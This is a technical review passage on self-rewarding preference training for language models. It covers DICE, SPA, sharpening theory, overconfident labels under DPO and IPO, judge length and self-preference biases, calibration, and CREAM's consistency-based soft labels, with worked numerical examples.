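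In each round, the model writes 16 answers to every prompt. The answer with the highest implicit reward becomes "chosen", the one with the lowest becomes "rejected", and DPO trains the model on these pairs. The reference for the implicit reward is the model from one round earlier, so in the second round the reward reflects only what the model learned in the first.

DICE has two additions to this basic loop. The first is a correction for length. With the plain implicit reward, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, so DICE subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward:

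$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. A search finds the value of $\alpha$ that brings the average difference in length closest to zero. With $\alpha = 0.023$, this difference went from 1,031 characters to −21. The other addition is replay, which mixes the new pairs with some from a set of about 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, so that the model doesn't learn only from its own labels. For Zephyr, an even mix worked best.

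Chen and colleagues compared DICE with further DPO on the old pairs and with labels from prompting the model as a judge. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on old pairs | 13.40% | 4.96% | 20.22% | 21.04% |
| Prompted judge | 15.36% | 14.14% | 20.30% | 21.80% |
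| DICE | 19.03% | 20.71% | 25.08% | 27.55% |

Zephyr started at 12.69% and Llama-3 at 18.20%. The researchers tuned some training settings on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which may inflate all the methods' scores, but DICE was also ahead on Arena-Hard.

DICE's lead depends heavily on the two additions. When the researchers removed both from the Zephyr experiment, one round of implicit-reward labels brought the win rate to only 13.32%, lower than with the prompted judge. Restoring the length correction alone raised it to 18.88%. Much of the apparent advantage of implicit reward over prompted judging seems to come from removing a bias towards long answers.

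The researchers also measured directly how accurate the self-reward labels were, which is rarely done. On 500 pairs from DICE's first round, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. So the implicit reward was the best of the three at labelling the model's own answers, but GPT-4o still disagreed with about three in ten of its labels. The pairs came from DICE's training set, which contains the answers that its reward had placed furthest apart, so agreement may well be lower on closer pairs.

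Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds. They also warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

### SPA: spreading a small set of preferences

DICE needs a model that has already learned from a large preference dataset. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a much smaller set. Their method, SPA, starts with 2,000 labelled pairs, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback. They used DPO to train a Mistral-7B model on these pairs; until then, it had learned only to imitate good answers. Then they ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the one with the higher implicit reward was labelled "chosen". SPA also softens the labels of the 10% of pairs the model is least confident about.

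The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.58% at the start, 9.03% after DPO on the 2,000 pairs, and 15.39% after the three rounds. A Zephyr model trained on all the UltraFeedback labels reached 11.75%. SPA also trained on fresh answers from its own model, which can bring large gains by themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that self-made labels are better than the originals.

A fairer comparison is between labellers that all rate fresh answers. Without the softened labels, SPA reached 14.41%. The same loop reached 11.87% with labels from PairRM, an outside reward model trained on about 500,000 pairs, and 9.28% with the model prompted as a judge. Kim and colleagues trained this judge on the same 2,000 preference pairs that SPA used, rewritten as grading examples. They suggest that PairRM did worse because the policy's answers became less like the text PairRM was trained on,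 while the implicit reward changed along with the policy.

Another of their experiments isolates the value of the reference model. They took the model after one round, when its win rate was 10.57%, and ran the second round with labels from different sources:

| Labels for the second round | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Implicit reward, original model as reference | 15.08% |
| Implicit reward, previous round's model as reference | 13.73% |
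| PairRM | 13.57% |
| Log-probability, no reference model | 12.83% |

Using log-probability alone as the reward gave the smallest improvement. Measuring it against the original model helped most, perhaps because this keeps the effect of the 2,000 labelled pairs in every later reward.

SPA's performance still depends on how many labels it starts with. After two rounds, the win rate was 10.36% with a seed of 0.8% of UltraFeedback and 18.52% with a seed of 10%. Kim and colleagues also tried it with no seed pairs, using an instruction-tuned Mistral as the policy and the untuned base model as the reference. The implicit reward then measures how much more likely instruction tuning made a response. The win rate rose only from 10.14% to 11.59%.

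As with DICE, the gains stopped early. With the standard 3.3% seed, the length-controlled win rate fell from 16.23% after two rounds to 15.39% after three, while the ordinary win rate kept rising. Answers grew longer over training, and on MT-Bench the model hardly improved at coding and got worse at mathematics.

### Sharpening

SPA and DICE both begin with some preference labels, but a model can train on its own answers without any labels if the reward is log-probability. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how this could help, given that self-training can't create information the model lacks. They propose that a model may hold knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't reveal. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be intractable.

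Suppose a model begins its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, so each complete answer that begins with A has a probability of 0.06. Only one ending can follow B, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, begins with A and misses the most likely answer. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer when that answer has a probability above 0.5.

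They use the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the answers to which it gives the highest self-reward. When the reward is log-probability, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective is simple:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Take a question with three possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing by 0.38 gives the probabilities after one round, and doing the same again gives those after two:

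| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

If A is right, the chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to 87%. If B is right, the chance falls from 30% to 11%, and the model becomes increasingly confident in a wrong answer. The calculation is the same in both cases because it doesn't use the correct answer.

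Average accuracy can hide this. Imagine many questions with the same starting probabilities, where A is right on 60% of them and B on the rest. Accuracy rises from 42% to about 56% after two rounds and approaches 60% with more, even as the model becomes confidently wrong on the other 40% of questions. If A were right on fewer than 37.5% of the questions, continued sharpening would leave average accuracy lower than at the start.

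Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on how often a model's most likely answer is correct. Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 50 answers to each question and keeping the most likely one. They used GPT-3.5 and small models from the Phi, Llama and Mistral families, on tasks such as mathematics, logic and science questions. In every combination of model and task, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones, and keeping the most likely answer worked better than sampling one at random. This method also beat greedy decoding in many combinations, but not all.

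The method failed in two ways. Llama-3.2-3B was sometimes so weak at a task that its probabilities did not reliably indicate which answers were correct. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most likely answers were often short and left out the reasoning needed to solve the problem. In both cases, choosing from more samples could lower accuracy.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on their own most likely answers. For Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy rose by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K relative to greedy decoding. They had picked combinations that looked promising in the sampling test and reported the best checkpoint from each run, so typical gains are probably smaller.

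All these tasks have definite answers. A correct answer can be the most likely one because many lines of reasoning lead to it, but there is less reason to expect the most likely essay to be the best. This may partly explain why log-probability was the weakest labelling method in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which used general instructions.

### What the guarantees cover

Huang and colleagues analyse a single round of training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to repeated rounds, in which the reward is always the log-probability under the current model. Their central quantity is the policy condition number:

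$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most probable answer in round $t$. In the example above, $\kappa$ is $1/0.5 = 2$ at the start, then 1.52, then 1.16. A large $\kappa$ means the model spreads its probability over many answers.

Fu and colleagues call the model's own most likely answer, $y_t^*$, the "optimal" response. They say training fails if the model gives that answer a probability of one half or less, so a model that ends up 87% sure of a wrong answer counts as a success.

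Their first theorem is about the limits of a single round. For any self-rewarding algorithm there are hard cases in which the failure rate is at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. If $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$, one round can't reliably make the model confident. This happens easily with long answers. If the likeliest answer has 200 tokens and none of them has a probability above 0.9, that answer has a probability of at most $0.9^{200}$, so its contribution to $\kappa_0$ is at least 1.4 billion.

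The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\frac{S + F_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad F_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the smallest gap between the most likely answer and the second most likely, and $c$ is the lowest probability of the most likely answer on any prompt in any round. The term $F_T$, which captures the starting model's influence, shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows, while $S$ stays the same. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, and that this explains why self-rewarding works.

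The definition of $c$ makes this conclusion much weaker than it sounds. Because $c$ covers every round, including the starting model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the fading term $F_T$ is never larger than the lasting term $S$. Suppose $n$ is 10,000, $c$ is 0.01 and $\kappa_0$ has its largest possible value, 100. The sum $S + F_T$ is then 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. Extra rounds can at most halve the bound, and if the starting model has very low confidence on even one prompt, $c$ is small and the bound stays high.

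Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and don't fit it to any external preference. They work out the result in detail for linear softmax models, which are far simpler than the transformers behind current language models, and leave transformers to future work. They cite Yuan and colleagues' results, in which gains came early and then slowed, as consistent with the theory. But the rewards in that work came from written gradings, and the theorems apply only when the reward is log-probability.

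## How a close comparison becomes an overconfident label

Self-rewarding training labels one answer as chosen and another as rejected, without recording how close the comparison was. This happens whether the model grades its answers in writing or by their probabilities.

### From a slight lean to a certain label

Suppose a judge favours the first of two answers by 55 to 45. If it always reports the answer it favours, it picks the first every time and the label is 1, so repeating the question would not show how close the comparison was.

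A judge that leans 55 to 45 towards the first answer, and samples its verdicts in that proportion, would pick the first answer about 55 times in 100. Each label would still be 0 or 1, but the labels would average about 0.55. Sampling matters even if training uses each pair only once, because a network generalises across similar pairs. For example, a judge might lean 55 to 45 towards the fuller answer in each of 100 pairs that contrast a short answer with a slightly fuller one. If it samples its verdicts, about 55 labels favour the fuller answer and 45 favour the short one, so the model learns a weak preference for fuller answers. If it always reports its favourite, all 100 labels favour the fuller answer.

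A majority vote among sampled verdicts loses the same information. A majority of 11 verdicts would favour the first answer 63% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84% of the time. Keeping the 0.55 requires recording the share of the votes, not just the winner.

DPO can use such a share directly. The loss in the previous section took a label of 0 or 1 for each pair, but it works equally well with a share $q$ in between. Its slope with respect to the margin $m$ is then $\sigma(m) - q$. The loss is therefore lowest where the policy's implied probability equals the label, at $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Dividing this margin by $\beta$ gives the difference between the two implicit rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are:

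| Label | Best margin | Difference in implicit reward | Change in the odds, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 7.4 times |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 11 | 59,000 times |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 46 | 9 × 10¹⁹ times |
| 1 | none | no limit | no limit |

With a hard label, the slope is $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is below zero at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. At a margin of 0.20, where the slope for a label of 0.55 would be about zero, the slope for the hard label is still 90% of its initial size. At a margin of 4.6, it is 2%. Training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so the margin stays finite, but its final size depends on the learning rate and the length of the run, not on how close the comparison was.

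Wang and colleagues use the term "overconfident preference labeling" for what happens when a self-rewarding loop forces the model to choose between answers of similar quality and then treats the choice as correct. They trust a label less when successive versions of the model disagree about it, whereas label smoothing replaces every 1 with a lower number.

### How certain preferences disable the KL penalty

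Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the KL penalty loses its force as preferences approach certainty. They write RLHF and DPO as cases of one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $y$ is an answer from the policy, $y'$ is an answer from whichever model supplied the comparisons, and $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$. The function $\Psi$ turns a probability of winning into a reward. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both use the log odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Going from a 50% chance of winning to 60% then adds as much reward as going from 99% to 99.33%. At 100% the reward is infinite, and no finite penalty can offset it, so the best policy gives the losing answer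 a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\tau$.

True preferences are rarely so extreme, but small samples often make them look that way. If people would choose the first answer 80% of the time, three independent raters will all choose it 51% of the time. With one label per pair, the data always look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward model underfits the data, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model.

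Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets $\Psi(q) = q$. The reward is now the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. For a labelled pair, this leads to the loss

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is a difference of 5, and the loss pushes back if the policy goes past it. If DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ produced the same difference, the margin would be 0.5 and the implied preference 62%.

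Suppose there are two answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the first always wins. DPO raises the first answer's probability to 100% for every $\tau$, while IPO raises it to 99.3% with $\tau = 0.1$ and 62% with $\tau = 1$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with three answers, where each pair was compared once. DPO put all its probability on the winner however strong the penalty was, while IPO stayed near its starting point when the penalty was strong. They tested only toy problems and left language models to future work.

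IPO limits the damage from an overconfident label, but it can't recover the lost probability of 0.55. If the judge always picks the response it favours, the close pair gets a target of 5, the same as a decisive win. If the judge samples its verdicts, the labels partly cancel, and the loss $0.55(h-5)^2 + 0.45(h+5)^2$ is lowest at $h = 0.5$, so the deterministic judge moves the policy ten times as far on the same evidence.

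A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO sets its target relative to the reference model, which may give the wrong answer a much higher probability. If the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 8 below that for the rejected one, raising the difference by 5 still leaves the chosen answer 3 below. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both probabilities can move far from the reference model's together. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) still bases one of its training methods on IPO, because IPO's bounded preferences can't overwhelm the KL term as DPO's implicit reward can.

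### Where the errors come from in self-judging

Hard labels do more harm when many comparisons are close, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how common close comparisons are. Twenty models answered 100 general questions, and two strong judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Depending on the model, between 53% and 73% of possible comparisons with other models' answers were this close. The two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so in most comparisons the gap between the answers was smaller than the usual disagreement between judges. The models ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, so four samples from a single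 policy may well be even closer in quality.

Self-rewarding loops avoid some near-ties by pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, but this introduces another distortion. Suppose that all the answers to a prompt are equally good and that the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is:

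| Answers per prompt | Used in | Expected gap, from errors alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The original self-rewarding loop | 1.0 |
| 7 | Meta-Rewarding | 1.4 |
| 16 | DICE | 1.8 |

Sampling more answers therefore widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores, even when the answers are equally good. If the answers' true quality varies as much as the grading errors do, about half of the observed gap is real. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored answers still gets the order right more often than choosing two at random, but the gap between their scores overstates the difference in quality. Averaging three gradings, as Yuan and colleagues did, would cut independent errors by about 40%, but it would not reduce an error that recurs in every grading, such as a bias toward long answers.

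The order in which a judge sees two answers can also decide a close comparison. Yang and colleagues showed their judges pairs of equally good answers by other models, in both orders. Their figures imply that the judge chose the same answer both times in about 84% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54% for Llama-3.3-70B and 16% for Llama-3.1-8B, though replies that named neither answer would also lower these rates. Many self-rewarding experiments use models about as small as Llama-3.1-8B. If a loop shows such a judge each pair once, in random order, many of its labels are little better than random, though these errors tend to cancel over many pairs.

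Length bias doesn't cancel out, because it favours the same kind of answer every time. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, after the researchers controlled for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. Some of this gain could be deserved, because a longer medical answer may be more complete.

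### Self-preference when quality is held constant

A model may also favour an answer because the model itself wrote it. A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since a strong model should win often. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the eight judges together also ranked it first by a wide margin.

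To separate bias from quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven models gave them. All eight models placed their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers were shown without the names of the models that wrote them, and adding the names reduced the average bias by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places.

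Random error could explain part of this bias for the weakest models, because a judge that ranks with random error will put bad answers, including its own, nearer the middle of the list. But random error would move Claude Opus 5's answers down, and Opus 5 still placed them 0.97 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were already near the middle on average, so random error can't explain its bias either. The study can't yet show which judges were right because the physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers.

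Yang and colleagues found a less uniform pattern. They measured how often each judge picked its own answer over an equally good one from another model, then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it picked a given answer when it had written neither. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, 31 percentage points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline. When the more biased judges compared answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the result, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%.

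Much of what earlier studies measured as self-preference may have been uncertainty. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability a judge model gave its own wrong or inferior answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Any extra probability the judge gives its own answer is self-preference, and the rest is poor judging. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 33%, but it gave other models' wrong answers slightly more.

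This kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the experiments they repeated. Those experiments included the tests from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which had used a panel of other models to control for quality. About half the results lost statistical significance. A real bias remained in some cases. On multiple-choice questions, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 19 percentage points more support than other models' wrong answers. The judges in these experiments are older than those in the medical study, so the 89.6% may not apply to current models.

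In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. They rated their own selections 0.18 points higher after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness. This preference fell to almost zero when the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. In a second experiment, however, calling a selection "your own" raised its score by about 0.4 points compared with attributing it to another model, regardless of who had made it.

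The bias disappeared when the judges saw no prose, which suggests that the bias in the medical study comes from style or familiar reasoning and not from a model recognising its own output. This is only tentative evidence because the tasks and models differed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that judges favour text that is predictable to them.

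This explanation matters for self-rewarding because the policy usually writes both answers in a pair. A bonus for authorship would go to both and cancel out, but a bonus for predictable text would usually favor one answer, the one more typical of the model. The judge would then tend to pick that answer, which pushes the policy in the same direction as the sharpening described in the previous section.

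### How well judges know when they are wrong

Sampling a judge's verdicts gives a sensible soft label only if the judge's own probabilities are sensible. A judge is well calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Researchers often measure the shortfall with the expected calibration error. They sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

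$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_i - \text{confidence}_i\,\big|$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of verdicts in group $i$ and $N$ is the total.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured confidence in up to three ways: by asking the judge for a number, by taking ten sampled votes and counting the winner's share, and by reading the probabilities of the tokens that named each answer. A selection of the results, with calibration error in percentage points:

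| Judge | Accuracy | Error, stated confidence | Error, ten votes | Error, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |

(The accuracy is from the test with stated confidence, and it changed little with the other methods except for DeepSeek-R1, which reached 85.4% with ten votes.)

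GPT-4o's result with ten votes is what one would expect from a judge that is right half the time and almost always unanimous. Recording the share of its votes, instead of rounding the label up to 1, would therefore not prevent overconfidence on a close comparison. If the share is 0.97, the soft label's target margin is 3.5, or a difference of 35 in implicit reward, even though the verdict is no better than a guess.

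JudgeBench consists of hard cases, so calibration on ordinary pairs is probably better. Some accuracies, such as Mistral-Nemo's 20%, were so far below 50% that guessing between two options is hard to accept as the explanation. Tian and colleagues may have counted a verdict as an error if it changed with the order of the responses, which would raise the calibration error of judges with a position bias. The better judges in the table show that overconfidence isn't inevitable, but a loop can't use a better-calibrated judge if the judge has to be the policy.

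One could instead fit a correction that lowers a stated 97% to, say, 60%. This requires pairs with trusted labels, and the correction might not hold elsewhere. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats moving such a correction from one subject area to another as a separate source of failure. This failure can arise even when the judge and the answers stay fixed, and in self-rewarding training both keep changing.

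### Rewarding answers that sound sure

Answers can be overconfident as well as labels, and the Kimi K2 rubrics could encourage this by favouring decisive answers over hedged ones. The two problems can occur separately, because a close comparison can produce an overconfident label for a cautious answer, while a label of the right strength can still reward an overconfident answer.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favour stated confidence regardless of answer quality. The researchers took answers from RewardBench, a collection of paired chosen and rejected answers for testing reward models. They made two copies of each answer, identical except that one ended with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. Both a conventional reward model and the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model usually rated the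 high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the rejected one in its original pair. When the researchers gave the rejected answer a high confidence score and the chosen answer a low one, the models also rated the rejected answer higher much more often than before.

This may explain another of their findings, that models report higher confidence after preference training than before. However, the experiment only tested a number added at the end, and a reward model might score confident prose differently.

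One of the remedies that Leng and colleagues propose is to give the reward model further training on the same kind of copies. It learns to prefer the high score on a chosen answer and the low score on a rejected one. With Llama-3-8B, using the corrected reward model reduced calibration error on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Another remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

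$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.4 to the reward of an answer that scores 0.5 above the average and subtracts 0.4 from the reward of one that scores 0.5 below it.

Both remedies rely on an existing judgement of which answers are good, from the preference labels in one case and the reward model in the other. They can stop a model from earning reward by claiming to be sure, but if that judgement is wrong, they will teach the model to be confident in the wrong answers.

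## Trusting labels only as far as model versions agree

Correcting an overconfident label usually requires trusted labels from outside, which a self-rewarding loop doesn't have, but the loop can use earlier versions of its own model. In CREAM, Wang and colleagues have the current model and the previous one rank the same answers, and soften the labels when the rankings differ. The idea comes from using several reward models to judge the same answers. They often disagree when two answers are of similar quality, so disagreement suggests that the label deserves little confidence. CREAM uses the previous version of the model instead of a set of separate reward models.

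### From two rankings to a soft label

A round of CREAM has five steps:

1. The current model samples five answers to each prompt.
2. It ranks them by implicit reward, measured against the original model from before any fine-tuning.
3. The previous version of the model ranks the same five answers.
4. A statistic called Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree on each prompt. The average over all prompts gives the consistency rate, $C$.
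5. The best and worst answers in the current model's ranking become "chosen" and "rejected", and DPO trains on the pair with $C$ as a soft label.

To compute Kendall's tau, take every possible pair among the $N$ answers, count the pairs that the rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{N(N-1)/2}, \qquad C = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

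Identical rankings give a tau of 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1. $C$ is simply the share of pairs in the same order. The loss gives this share to the label and the rest to the opposite label, where $m$ is the margin:

$$-C \log \sigma(m) - (1-C)\log \sigma(-m)$$

Suppose the current model ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E, and the previous version ranks them B, A, D, E, C. They disagree on three of the ten pairs: A and B, C and D, and C and E. Tau is therefore (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, and the consistency rate is 0.7. If the rate also averages 0.7 over the other prompts, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, which is a difference in implicit reward of 8.5 when $\beta = 0.1$. Training reduces the margin if it exceeds that value, whereas training on a hard label would keep increasing it.

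In this example, both versions prefer A to E, the training pair, but the label is only 0.7 because the agreement rate $C$ includes close comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. Two versions probably agree more often about the best and worst answers than about the average pair, so $C$ may understate their agreement on training pairs.

Wang and colleagues derive the soft label from a penalty on confident preferences. They add $\lambda$ times the term $-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$ to the DPO loss. This term is smallest when the policy gives both answers an equal chance of being preferred. Collecting the terms gives

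$$-(1+\lambda)\log\sigma(m) - \lambda \log\sigma(-m)$$

Dividing by $1+2\lambda$ makes the two weights add up to one, so the penalty is equivalent to a soft label of

$$C_\lambda = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}$$

CREAM then sets $\lambda$ to the share of pairs on which the two versions disagree. For small $\lambda$, the formula is close to $1-\lambda$, the share of pairs on which they agree, and CREAM uses this simpler value. The approximation is poor when disagreement is common. With 30% disagreement, the exact formula gives 0.81 and the approximation gives 0.70.

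### Results on Llama models

Wang and colleagues compared CREAM with plain self-rewarding, using implicit reward for the labels in both. A third method took its labels from InternLM2, an outside reward model, supplemented with the correct answers to the benchmark tasks' training questions. These are average accuracies over the five benchmarks:

| Model and method | Before the rounds | After one round | After two rounds |
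|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain self-rewarding | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama-2, outside reward | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |
| Llama-3, plain self-rewarding | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
| Llama-3, outside reward | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

CREAM mostly prevented damage to Llama-2, which lost nine points under the plain loop and gained about one under CREAM. It gained ten with the outside reward, so it could have improved much more than it did with its own labels. The pattern was the same for a larger Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, whose average fell from 55.41% to 49.33% under the plain loop and rose to 57.46% under CREAM.

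With Llama-3, CREAM finished ahead of the model trained on the outside reward, but almost all of its lead came from the mathematics test GSM8K. In the second round, the outside-reward model fell from 80.82% to 76.04% on that test, while CREAM reached 81.73%. On the four multiple-choice tests, CREAM averaged 83.8% and the outside-reward model averaged 83.6%.

CREAM's scores also fell less over more rounds. Its Llama-3 average peaked at 83.65% after three rounds and was still 82.73% after five, when the plain loop had fallen to 68.59%. When the researchers replaced implicit reward with prompted grading, CREAM finished at 80.59% and the plain loop at 77.17%. Here the soft labels prevented the loss but barely improved on the starting model.

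Some of the roughly 21,000 training prompts came from Open Assistant, and the rest came from the training splits of the same five benchmarks, without the answers. The model therefore practised on questions much like those in the test. The plain loop used the same prompts, so the comparison is fair, but the gains could be smaller on ordinary user requests that don't resemble the benchmarks.

### Does agreement pick out the doubtful labels?

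Wang and colleagues designed CREAM with near ties in mind, but the algorithm averages $C$ over all prompts, so a near tie gets the same label as a decisive win. In effect, CREAM is label smoothing, with the amount of smoothing measured again each round.

Wang and colleagues did try giving each prompt its own rate. Llama-3 then finished at 82.24%, about a point lower than with the average. They suggest that averaging gives a less noisy estimate, which is plausible when each prompt offers only ten pairs to compare. They also tried keeping hard labels for prompts whose rate exceeded a threshold and softening only the rest:

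| Prompts with softened labels | Average after two rounds |
|---|---|
| None (plain self-rewarding) | 80.71% |
| Rate up to 0.3 | 81.78% |
| Rate up to 0.5 | 82.27% |
| Rate up to 0.7 | 82.32% |
| Rate up to 0.9 | 83.38% |
| All (CREAM) | 83.37% |

Accuracy rose by another point when the softening extended beyond prompts with low agreement to those on which the versions largely agreed. In the second round of CREAM itself, nearly 95% of prompts had an agreement rate above 0.8. Much of the gain thus seems to come from softening labels that the agreement test would have passed, rather than from catching doubtful ones.

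Softening the labels does more than shrink each update. The researchers also tried multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25, which reduces the effect of every pair but leaves the labels hard. That model finished at 81.32%, two points below CREAM. With hard labels, a smaller weight slows the growth of the margin but doesn't cap it.

The approximation in the formula can also reverse a preference label. Under the exact formula, the soft label never falls below one half, however large the penalty, so at worst it treats the two answers as equal. The rate that CREAM uses instead can fall to 0. For Llama-3 under the plain loop, Wang and colleagues measured a rate of 0.39 between the first two versions. Used as a soft label, 0.39 puts the target margin at −0.45, so training would teach the model to prefer, with 61% confidence, the answer marked "rejected". The exact formula would give a soft label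 of 0.73 for the same disagreement.

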